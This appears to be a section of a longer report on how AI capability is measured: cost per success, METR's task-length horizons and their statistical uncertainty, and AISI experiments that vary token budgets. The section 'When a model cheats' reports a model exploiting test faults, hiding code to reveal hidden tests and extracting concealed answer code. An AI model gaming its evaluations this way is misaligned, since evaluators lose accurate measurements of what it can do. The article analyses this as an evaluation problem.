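| Human-equivalent spending with a $100 budget | $22 | $68 |
| Expenditure horizon | $22 | $46 |
| Largest saving compared with a person | $21 | $12 |
| Cost advantage at a score of 40% | 22 times | 2 times |

### Cost per success

For someone who can keep trying until an attempt works, the relevant number may be the average price of one success. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define it for a given problem as the expected cost of an attempt, *C*, divided by the chance that the attempt succeeds, *R*:

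$$v=\frac{C}{R}$$

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *R*, the first success takes 1/*R* attempts on average. An attempt that costs $10 and works 5% of the time therefore costs an average of $200 per success. If the model never succeeds, the cost per success is infinite.

To compare models with people, Erol and colleagues send each problem to the model or to a human expert, whichever is cheaper, and assume that the expert is almost always right. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the average cost was $2.85 with OpenAI's o1 reasoning model available and $15.33 with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that is far cheaper per token. Both models could do two-digit addition, so the small model was cheaper there, and o1 cost about 400 times as much. Taking a majority vote over three or four answers didn't lower the cost on any of the six benchmarks. These models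 are old, but the ranking of newer ones can also change with the task, because a low price per token saves little when a model usually fails.

Irregular, a company that tests the cyber capabilities of AI models, argues for using cost per success in security. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* reports that a leading model solved a challenge involving misused cryptography in 1.7% of runs. At $3.81 a run, each success cost $224 on average. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat such a challenge as practically solved, since many attackers can afford $224 and lose little when an attempt fails.

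That holds for an attacker who has many targets and doesn't mind which one they breach, but not for a government agency breaking into one sensitive system, where a failed attempt may alert the defenders and lead them to block that route. Irregular recognises this exception. In such cases, the chance of success within the first few attempts matters more than the average price.

Like pass@k, cost per success has to be calculated task by task. If every attempt costs $10 and an agent always solves half of the tasks in a test and never solves the others, the pooled figure is $20 per success. But each success costs $10 on the half it solves, and no amount of spending would produce a success on the rest.

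A task with no successes still gives some information if the tester reports the spending. The 3/*n* limit for harmful outputs also applies to successes, so the cost per success is probably at least a third of the total spent. A tester who has spent $10,000 on many equal, independent runs without a success can put that cost above about $3,300, while one who stopped at $200 can only put it above about $67.

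The budget per attempt changes the cost per success too. In an invented example, each run spends its full budget, and the agent succeeds 1% of the time with $1, 20% with $5 and 30% with $20. The average cost per success is then $100, $25 and $67 respectively. This cost is high when the budget is so small that it cuts off too many runs that would have worked, or so large that too much of it goes to runs that have already gone wrong. It is lowest at the budget where a small further increase would raise the average cost of a run and the success rate by the same percentage.

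AISI and Irregular found this pattern of a fall followed by a rise on subsets of difficult cyber challenges. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* suggests using the low point to choose a budget. This makes sense for estimating the price of an attack, but it's a poor way to find a model's limits. In the invented example, a tester who stopped at $5 per run would miss a third of the successes available at $20.

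### The dispute over single scores

In a 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, the AI researcher Noam Brown argues that single-number benchmarks obscure both capability and trends that matter for safety. He wants evaluators to plot performance against compute, and developers to update their safety frameworks to account for realistic use at high budgets. McFadyen and colleagues ask for much the same, and add that comparisons between model generations should cover a wide range of compute at matched budgets. AISI also asks evaluators to at least state their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time. Without these, a reader can't tell a weak model from one that ran out of budget.

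Capability curves are less expensive to measure than they may seem. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's cyber runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At the average price, five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,600. Most of that pays for the high token limit, and a tester who has paid for the long runs can draw the curve by recording when each success came.

An agent's score partway through a long run may differ from the score it would get if it had been told the run would be short. METR points out that a person would work differently with a day than with a week, and that nobody knows how large this effect is for agents. A buyer who plans to give the agent 1 million tokens should ideally test it with that limit.

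One score is enough when the curve flattens early. On HealthBench, AISI found that every model levelled off within the budget evaluators normally use, so plotting scores at larger budgets would add little. The tester may need to check that a new model also levels off, but doesn't have to publish a curve every time.

A low fixed token cap can also keep an old test useful. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), AISI limits each task to 2.5 million tokens and acknowledges that this understates what models can do. Without the cap, success rates are too high for it to calculate a task-length horizon. The cap may only delay this problem, because even with it Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so on five of them. The cap also affects the apparent speed of progress, since AISI later found a steeper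 trend at 50 million tokens. Capped scores are good for ranking models under the same limit, but they are a poor basis for estimating how dangerous those models are.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) object to leaving the budget open. In *AI Agents That Matter*, they warn that chasing accuracy alone invites unlimited spending. They cite AlphaCode, a programming system whose accuracy rose from near zero to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, they ran GPT-4 up to five times, with a little more randomness each time, until its code passed the example tests. No published agent they tested did significantly better than this method, and one cost over 50 times as much.

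A plot of accuracy against cost could satisfy Brown as well as Kapoor and colleagues. They differ more on whether to count gains from extra attempts. Kapoor and colleagues call retrying a "scientifically meaningless" way to raise accuracy, which is fair if the aim is to find out whether an agent is better designed. But Irregular's attacker succeeds even if the system only breaks in on the sixtieth try. A benchmark for agent designers should therefore compare agents at equal spending, while a test for dangerous capabilities should allow as much spending as the attacker could afford.

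Kapoor and colleagues recommend plotting the Pareto frontier, the line through the agents that give the best accuracy for their cost. The line can include mixtures of agents. At $10 per task, A and B each score 40%. A buyer can score 42% for the same average cost by sending a random 36% of the tasks to B at $26 each and the rest to A at $1 each. The buyer couldn't find this mixture from the two scores at $10 alone.

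Anyone drawing such a plot has to choose a unit for resource use, such as dollars or tokens. Kapoor and colleagues prefer dollars for buyers, who pay in dollars, but not for research on models, because prices change and large companies may pay less for computing. The choice can change the result. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for three of eight benchmarks when usage was measured in tokens, but only one when it was measured in dollars.

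Neither unit distinguishes thinking harder about a task from doing a longer task. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* recommends plotting the agent's cost as a fraction of the human cost of the same task. Suppose a test has two tasks, which cost $10 and $1,000 when a person does them, and the agent needs $1 for the first and $100 for the second. The agent's score rises from 50% at $1 to 100% at $100 if it is plotted against dollars, which looks as if the agent gains ability by thinking for longer. If the score is plotted against the fraction of human cost instead, it jumps from 0% to 100% at 10%, because the agent needs the same fraction for both tasks.

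## How task-length horizons are estimated and how uncertain they are

METR publishes task-length horizons to the minute, but its estimate for a leading model can change by several hours when it changes the tasks, the human completion times or the shape of the fitted curve. The growth rate of horizons is less uncertain, though it also depends on which models and tasks the analyst includes.

### Tasks and human times

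*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes METR's original suite of 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single steps that take people seconds, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password. Another 97 take people between one minute and 30 hours, and nearly all of these came from a collection called HCAST. The other seven were eight-hour machine learning research problems from RE-Bench. In one nine-minute task, the agent must fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. In one of the eight-hour tasks, it must make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. METR released a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026 (METR, 2026). It has 228 tasks, including 31 that take people eight hours or more, up from 14 in the original.

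METR measures a task's length by paying skilled contractors to complete it, with bonuses for success and speed, and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long, while an ordinary average would give two and a half. Across the suite, ordinary averages would be about 25% higher because a few very slow attempts pull them up. If nobody tried a task, or nobody succeeded, a researcher estimates its length. For the 31 longest tasks in the new suite, METR has human times for only 5 and estimates for the other 26.

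METR estimates the length of HCAST tasks using only contractors' successful attempts, which were 286 of about 460. Its pay scheme gave people a reason to guess or give up early and move on to a more profitable task, so many failures are poor evidence of how hard the task was. But people often failed the longer tasks more than half the time, and the successful times may come from the quickest people. METR therefore suspects its length estimates for these tasks are too short.

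Contractors also lack the background knowledge of someone who does the work every day. On five issues from METR's own code, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would predict. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that would take a capable newcomer two hours. If the ratios from those few issues held generally, someone already familiar with the work would need 7 to 24 minutes for the same tasks.

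### From test results to a horizon

METR runs an agent about six to eight times on each task and marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Where a task has a graded score, METR sets a pass mark. For RE-Bench, the mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. METR then fits a logistic curve, which gives the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*:

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}$$

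Here *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* is the slope. The curve is easiest to follow in odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, because each doubling of task length divides the odds by 2 to the power *β*. With a slope of 1 and a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the odds are 1 to 1 at 12 hours, 2 to 1 at 6 hours and 4 to 1 at 3 hours. Odds of 4 to 1 are an 80% chance, so the 80% horizon is 3 hours. For any success rate *p*,

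$$h_p=h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

A flatter curve gives a much shorter 80% horizon for the same 50% horizon:

| | Slope *β* = 1 | Slope *β* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% horizon | 3 hours | 1 hour 11 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 7 minutes | 20 seconds |

Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, had a slope close to 0.6, with a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. METR found that earlier models' 50% horizons were four to six times as long as their 80% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.8 and 1.

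METR chooses *h* and *β* to make the observed results as probable as possible, by maximising a weighted log-likelihood:

$$\sum_i w_i\left[S_i\ln p_i+(1-S_i)\ln(1-p_i)\right],\qquad w_i=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_i}}$$

*Sᵢ* is the share of successful attempts at task *i*, and *nᵢ* is the number of tasks in its family, a group of similar tasks such as crosswords of different sizes. The suite has about 80 families. The weights stop large families from dominating, so 16 tasks in one family count as much as four unrelated tasks.

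METR calculates the confidence interval with a bootstrap. It draws task families at random, allowing repeats, then tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks, and refits the curve. METR did this 10,000 times in the original paper. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. On Time Horizon 1.1, Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes.

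That interval accounts for chance in which tasks are in the suite and how the attempts turned out, but not for errors in the human times or a badly chosen curve. Because every model attempts the same tasks, an unusually easy set raises all the horizons together, which is why METR trusts the trend more than any one model's horizon.

The curve also does not show how tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

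### Two horizons from one curve

METR reads the 50% and 80% horizons off the same curve, so neither is an independent check on the other. Suppose an agent's results show 80% success on two-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is 8 hours if the curve's slope is 1, but 20 hours if the slope is 0.6. Results on tasks of quite different lengths help to determine the slope.

Very easy tasks have a surprisingly large influence on the fitted curve. A failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% lowers the log-likelihood about ten times as much as a failure on a task with a predicted rate of 50%, so a few odd failures on easy tasks can flatten the curve. In a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better.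 The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

A model can also end up with a lower 80% horizon by getting better at tasks it rarely completes, because the curve becomes flatter, according to METR's January 2026 post on the measure's limits. The post's author, who was also a main author on the original paper, would prefer a more flexible curve when the benchmark is large enough, but METR's suite had too few tasks to support more than a couple of extra parameters.

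In METR's own comparison of curves on held-out tasks, the best predictions came from an even simpler model that uses the same slope for every AI system. With a shared slope, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon. So when a system's 80% horizon looks unusually long or short for its 50% horizon, noise is a likely explanation.

This suite can't be used to estimate a 99% horizon. According to an estimate in the January post, that would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, which is more than the whole suite contains. Almost all of the tasks would also have to be free of faults. If 2% were faulty, no model could score above 98%, and the estimated 99% horizon would be zero however good the model was.

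### How far the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 moves

When METR wrote its March note, Opus 4.6 had the longest 50% horizon of any model METR had measured. Its horizon was therefore the closest to the upper limit of the task suite, which has no tasks longer than 30 hours. The assumptions affect estimates most near that limit.

| Method | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard curve, all tasks | 11 hours 59 minutes |
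| One slope for all models | about 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Correction for noisy human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, with the noise correction | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The standard figure already corrects a mistake in METR's software. Until 3 March 2026, the software penalised steep slopes (a form of regularization), which made every curve slightly too flat. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on those of earlier models. The penalty had also lowered the 80% horizons of all models.

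METR tried other curve shapes, including some that allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks and some that assume no particular formula. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. With the single-slope curve, which had predicted best, Opus 4.6's horizon was more than three and a half hours shorter than the standard estimate.

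About 15% of the tasks are public, so a developer could have trained a model on them, deliberately or by accident. Removing them and scoring only the private tasks usually changed a model's 50% horizon by no more than 5% to 10%, but it cut Opus 4.6's by 40%. Nearly all of that drop came from RE-Bench, where Opus 4.6 passed nearly every attempt at four tasks that Opus 4.5 had passed half the time or less. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. Opus 4.6 also does well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere, so its success on these tasks is probably real. Even so, a handful of tasks can add almost five hours to a horizon estimate.

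METR is least sure about the error caused by noise in the human times. Its analysis suggests that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of the true task length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. Some tasks rank among the longest only because someone overestimated them, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than their listed times. To correct for this, METR added extra noise to the times, recorded how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise to get its estimate of 7 hours 38 minutes. The correction is very uncertain, because adding about as much noise as the data already contain changed the horizon by anywhere from 0% to 150%.

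METR also tried capping its task-length estimates at 8 hours. This lowered recent models' 50% horizons by only 10% to 15%, and some stayed above 8 hours. These long horizons are therefore not caused by gross overestimates of how long the longest tasks take.

Accounting for failed human attempts instead raises the estimated horizons, by 28% to 47% in ErnestScribbler's (2026) reanalysis of METR's data, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. That would put Opus 4.6's horizon at 15 to 18 hours. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

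METR's corrections mostly lower the 50% horizon, while ErnestScribbler's raises it, and nobody has settled how much of each correction to apply. METR still thinks the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than the choice of analysis. On these figures, Opus 4.6's horizon could plausibly be between 5 and 18 hours, so a newer model with an estimate 20% higher may not have a longer horizon.

### How fast horizons double

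To estimate a trend, METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date. In the original paper, this gave a doubling time of 207 days for models from 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240 days. Later figures depend on the starting year and the suite:

| Models included | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196 days |
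| 2023 to 2025 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 to 2025 | 109 days | 89 days |

(METR did not rerun models from before 2023 on the new suite, so the 196 days in the right-hand column combines old and new estimates.)

Forecasts depend on which doubling time is used. To grow from 12 hours to 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, the horizon would have to double 3.8 times. That would take about 26 months with a doubling time of 207 days, 16 months with 131 days and 11 months with 89 days.

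Changing the tasks can change the trend, even when the models stay the same. METR's Time Horizon 1.1 lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them. The original paper also reports low confidence in a trend based only on leading models from 2024 and 2025, because it included just seven of them.

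A uniform error in the human times would not affect the doubling time. If METR overestimated the human time for every task by a factor of two, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the slope of the line would stay the same. An error that affects only the longest tasks would change the doubling time, especially over a short period. If METR overestimated just those tasks by a factor of two, and the newest models gained one false doubling as a result, the doubling time would be 10% too short over a period with ten measured doublings and a third too short over a period with three. Since most of METR's long tasks have no measured human times, METR's Tom Cunningham has warned that the organisation could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

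Something similar seems to have happened with SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs. Annotators had estimated how long each repair would take a person. Using these estimates, METR's method gave a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. The annotators had underestimated how long contractors would need for the easiest repairs, so the weaker models' horizons came out too short and growth looked too fast.

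In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which is reassuring about the trend. But the data were insufficient to test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people. If it had, hard tasks would look too short relative to easy ones, and growth would look too slow.

Equal steps in human time may not be equal steps in difficulty for an AI system. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems with a flexible curve that converts human time into difficulty for AI. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for these systems than a 2-minute one. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. On METR's new suite,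 GPT-4o, from 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had a horizon of about an hour. Some of the fast growth since 2024 may come from models crossing this easy stretch. Fithian's estimates also predicted held-out results better than METR's method did.

The data cannot show what shape the trend will take. For models up to March 2025, METR found that steady exponential growth fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which shoots up towards infinity. METR has seen no slowdown, but it warns that small differences in early data would lead to very different predictions of where growth might level off. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January update, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year and expects it to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending.

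Others expect growth to become faster than exponential, because a system able to do any human task would have an infinite horizon. The AI Futures Project's forecasts include a parameter for how much faster, and according to METR's January post, plausible values of this parameter give forecast dates for an automated programmer ranging from 2028 to 2050. The post's author stands by the long-run doubling time of six to seven months but thinks there is little evidence about the parameter's value.

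### When a model cheats

In June 2026 METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and got three very different horizons from the same runs. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting faults in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another it extracted concealed source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model tested with the same simple scaffold.

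| Scoring of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure makes the model look too weak if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success rewards the model for finding faults in the test. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most. If the model cheated mainly when a task was too hard for it, excluding those attempts also removes failures and makes the estimated horizon too long. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work, but the longest task in the suite takes 30 hours.

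Of the three estimates, 11.3 hours is the most believable. A horizon of 270 hours would imply that the model was far ahead of its rivals, and METR judged that it was not, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark results supplied by OpenAI. But METR notes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so a change in the instructions might move the estimated horizon by many hours without any change in the model's ability.

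### What critics dispute

METR shares its critics' concern about the shortage of long tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the expanded suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models pass most of it. In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that the suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. According to the January post, METR had done the minimum work needed to establish the long-run trend, because building tasks and timing people are both very expensive. The shortage therefore makes comparisons between the newest models less reliable, and affects the estimated doubling time since 2019 less.

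Other critics argue that the tasks are too tidy. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points to a lesser-known result from METR's original study, which scored tasks for "messiness", including whether the environment changes during the task and whether resources are limited. No model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half. The article argues that this should be the headline result, because the messier tasks are closer to real work. METR agrees that models do worse on messy tasks but found that performance had improved at a similar rate on both halves. The two positions are compatible, because the models in that study, the latest from early 2025, could have been far less useful at work than their horizons suggested and still have been improving as fast as the chart showed.

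Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. In a follow-up study, METR found roughly similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. For some work, human time may not predict success at all. OpenAI found no correlation between a model's success rate on freelance programming jobs and their price, which should roughly reflect the hours involved. METR's January post leaves this unexplained. METR accordingly describes its figures as horizons for software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and doesn't claim that they apply to office work in general.

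In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares these horizons with records of AI performance on research tasks inside AI companies. Naam puts the 80% horizon at about 9 minutes in Google's data and 16 minutes in OpenAI's, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Extrapolating METR's trend using a general index of AI capability gives horizons 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

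Part of that gap arises because METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as people who knew the code. Dividing the gap by those ratios still leaves a factor of roughly 2 to 8, which messier tasks might explain. Naam's comparison also relies on an extrapolation, because METR had not measured the newest models directly. Naam's more serious argument is that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predict. A constant difference between insiders and contractors can't explain a widening gap, but a few months of data from one company are weak evidence against a trend of several years.

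METR's newest task suite is meant to address some of these objections. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's results on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review, the suite adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended work. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

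The longer tasks should help METR distinguish between the best models, but how long they take humans is again an estimate, so the doubts about those times remain. The open-ended tasks are closer to what the critics asked for, but they are harder to score because METR's staff have to judge the results, whereas a program could mark earlier tasks as a pass or a fail.

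## Experiments that vary the compute budget

The reanalyses of METR's data reuse completed runs, so they can't show what the agents would have done with more tokens. Finding that out requires an experiment that keeps the models, tasks and scaffold the same but lets the runs continue much longer than usual. Published scores are a poor substitute because most are reported without a budget. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 published sources on the benchmarks they wanted to study and found that 42 gave no token limit, 57 no turn limit and 47 no time limit.

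### AISI's main experiment

A June 2026 experiment tested three Anthropic models (Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three OpenAI models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks. The team added AISI's earlier results on two cybersecurity tests, which covered six more models.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Tasks | Token limit per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | 86 | 10 million |
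| SWE-Bench Pro | Software repair | 100 | 30 million |
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 12 | 10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions from many fields | 100 | 5 million |
| HealthBench (hard questions) | Medical conversations | 100 | 10 million |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | Single hacking skills | 71 | 50 million |
| The Last Ones | A simulated attack on a company network | 1 | 100 million |

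On the first five benchmarks, each model did ten runs of every task, for about 24,000 runs in all. In half of the runs, the software only confirmed that it had saved each submitted answer. In the other half, it reported whether the answer was right (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned), and the run ended at the first fully correct answer.

A model could submit up to 999 answers per run. To limit repetition, GPT-4o-mini compared the model's latest answers and ended the run when three or more in a row meant the same thing. This rule affects how the curves should be read.

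### Gains beyond the usual budgets

McFadyen and colleagues took the scores at smaller budgets from the same long runs. They compared the score at the largest budget common in published tests with the score at their own budget limit, averaging over models and over runs with and without feedback.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Budget tested | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
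| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The last column, which is not in the paper, shows each gain divided by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets. By this measure, TerminalBench's curve rose almost as steeply as FrontierMath's between the two budgets. Its gain was only 1.3 points because 10 million tokens is just 1.4 times the usual budget. The curves for SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench were close to flat.

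The FrontierMath figure is the least reliable because it comes from only 12 tasks. Each task is worth 8.3 points, so the gain amounts to less than one and a half tasks. The gain also varied widely between models, and the newer ones may have been trained on some of these public problems. Humanity's Last Exam has a better sample, but its gain depended heavily on feedback, at 15.5 points with it and 8.3 without.

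### Why AISI also reports a gain of 25%

In July 2026 AISI wrote that raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance by about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, and that raising it from 1 million to 5 million improved performance by about 22% on Humanity's Last Exam. The 25% figure seems to contradict the tiny gains in the table, though both come from the same research programme.

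Most of the difference arises because McFadyen and colleagues measured from the top of the range of published limits. On TerminalBench, where each task has its own time limit, the longest is 3.3 hours, or about 7.3 million tokens. The median limit is only 15 minutes, and the shortest, 10 minutes, comes to just under 1 million tokens. For most TerminalBench tasks, then, 1 million tokens is closer to normal practice than 7.3 million. The published range for SWE-Bench Pro is wider still, from about 470,000 tokens to 16 million.

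The two sets of figures probably also use different units. AISI doesn't specify whether 25% means percentage points or a relative increase, but the result for Humanity's Last Exam suggests a relative increase. If going from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 11.9 percentage points, going from 1 million to 5 million can't have added 22, assuming that both figures come from the same runs. A relative increase of 22% is consistent with the 11.9-point gain, because the models averaged about 42% with the full budget and so would have scored 34% at 1 million tokens, a difference of 7.5 points.

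Success rates on the two software benchmarks rose from about 53% at 1 million tokens to about 66% at the top of the published range. An evaluator who stopped at 1 million tokens would miss about a fifth of the successes, but one who stopped at the top of the range would miss very few.

### What counts as a plateau

A curve counts as having reached a plateau only if it grew by less than 1 point per tenfold increase in budget over the last doubling. A doubling is about a third of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so a curve counts as still rising if the last doubling added more than about 0.3 points. Two extra successes during that doubling are enough on SWE-Bench Pro, where each curve rests on 500 runs, and one is enough on FrontierMath, where each rests on 60.

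That makes the label noisy for curves near the threshold. On SWE-Bench Pro, the curves for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 were still rising both with and without feedback, while the curve for Opus 4.5 was still rising only without feedback and the one for Opus 4.6 only with it. This pattern has no obvious explanation other than chance.

The results at the extremes are more convincing. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten were still improving on AISI's short cyber tasks at 50 million. On HealthBench, all six had levelled off before 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, Opus 4 and GPT-5 levelled off early, while most of the later models kept improving.

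A curve can also flatten because runs end before using all their tokens. Without feedback, between 92% and 100% of the runs on every benchmark except TerminalBench ended because the model was repeating itself. On TerminalBench, 34% of runs used all their tokens, while none did on HealthBench. The HealthBench result shows that these models, with no tools and nothing to look up, soon stopped producing different answers. It can't show that 10 million tokens of work on a medical question would be useless, because no model did that much. McFadyen and colleagues mention gaps in the models' knowledge, limits of the automatic scoring and an unsuitable scaffold as possible causes of the flat curve, but their data can't distinguish between them.

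AISI suggests that more compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. That fits the small gains on HealthBench, where models had no tools, and the large gains on the cyber tasks. Humanity's Last Exam fits less well, because models gained 8 points there despite also having no tools or feedback. SWE-Bench Pro allows plenty of checking, but its usual budget is so large that most of the benefit may come before that budget is reached.

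### What improved in newer models

A higher curve can mean that a model solves tasks its predecessors couldn't, solves the same tasks more often, or solves them with fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues call these reach, reliability and efficiency. A task is within reach if at least two runs solve it, so a single lucky success doesn't count. Reliability is the share of runs that solve such a task, and efficiency is the number of tokens the model writes before solving it.

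They fitted each quantity to the models' release dates. For a task of average difficulty, the estimated changes from the oldest model to the newest are:

| Benchmark | Tasks within reach | Share of runs solved | Tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 points | +61 points | −32% (not significant) |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | +49 points | +22 points | −75% |
| TerminalBench | +25 points | +15 points | −33% |
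| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 points | +22 points | +7% (not significant) |
| HealthBench | +10 points | +1 point (not significant) | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 points | +10 points | −19% |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude from this that progress came mainly from reach and reliability. Reach improved on all six benchmarks, while token use fell clearly on four. But a token limit makes some gains in efficiency look like gains in reach. Suppose an older model needs 60 million tokens for a cyber task and a newer one needs 30 million. With a limit of 50 million, the older model fails and the newer one succeeds, so the task counts as newly reached, with no saving in tokens.

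On the 27 cyber tasks that every model could solve, where the analysis can detect token savings, the newest model needed about 60% fewer tokens than the oldest.

AISI's claim that newer models gain more from extra compute is true of some benchmarks. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the cyber tasks, newer models' scores rose more steeply with extra compute once the models had begun to succeed. On the other three benchmarks, the steepness was only weakly related to release date. Newer models also did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite, which is not visible in the averages.

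### Second tries and feedback

Part of the benefit of a long run is simply that the model may answer again. From the first submission to the best point reached later, solve rates rose on every benchmark:

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 points | 25.2 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 points | 16.0 points |
| HealthBench | 12.7 points | 15.7 points |
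| TerminalBench | 8.4 points | 12.4 points |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 points | 7.5 points |

Feedback made a statistically clear difference to final success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On those two benchmarks, successful runs with feedback used slightly more submissions than successful runs without it, so feedback didn't get models to the answer sooner. It probably helped mainly by keeping a model searching when it would otherwise have settled on a wrong answer.

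As with other retries, only someone who can check the answers can benefit from the gain from feedback. An attacker knows when a break-in has worked, but someone who asks a model a hard chemistry question usually can't tell whether the answer is right. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam to prevent guessing, though a model can still hit a short numerical answer by guessing repeatedly. For users who can't check the answers, the gain of 9.3 points is the better guide.

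Even that is generous, because it counts a run as successful if any of its submissions is correct. This made no difference only on SWE-Bench Pro, where models that found a correct repair kept it. The findings about budgets held when the team counted only the first or only the last submission, so the scoring inflates the curves more than it distorts their shape. In a small pilot, a model that chose among the submissions recovered much of the score lost by counting only one, on some benchmarks.

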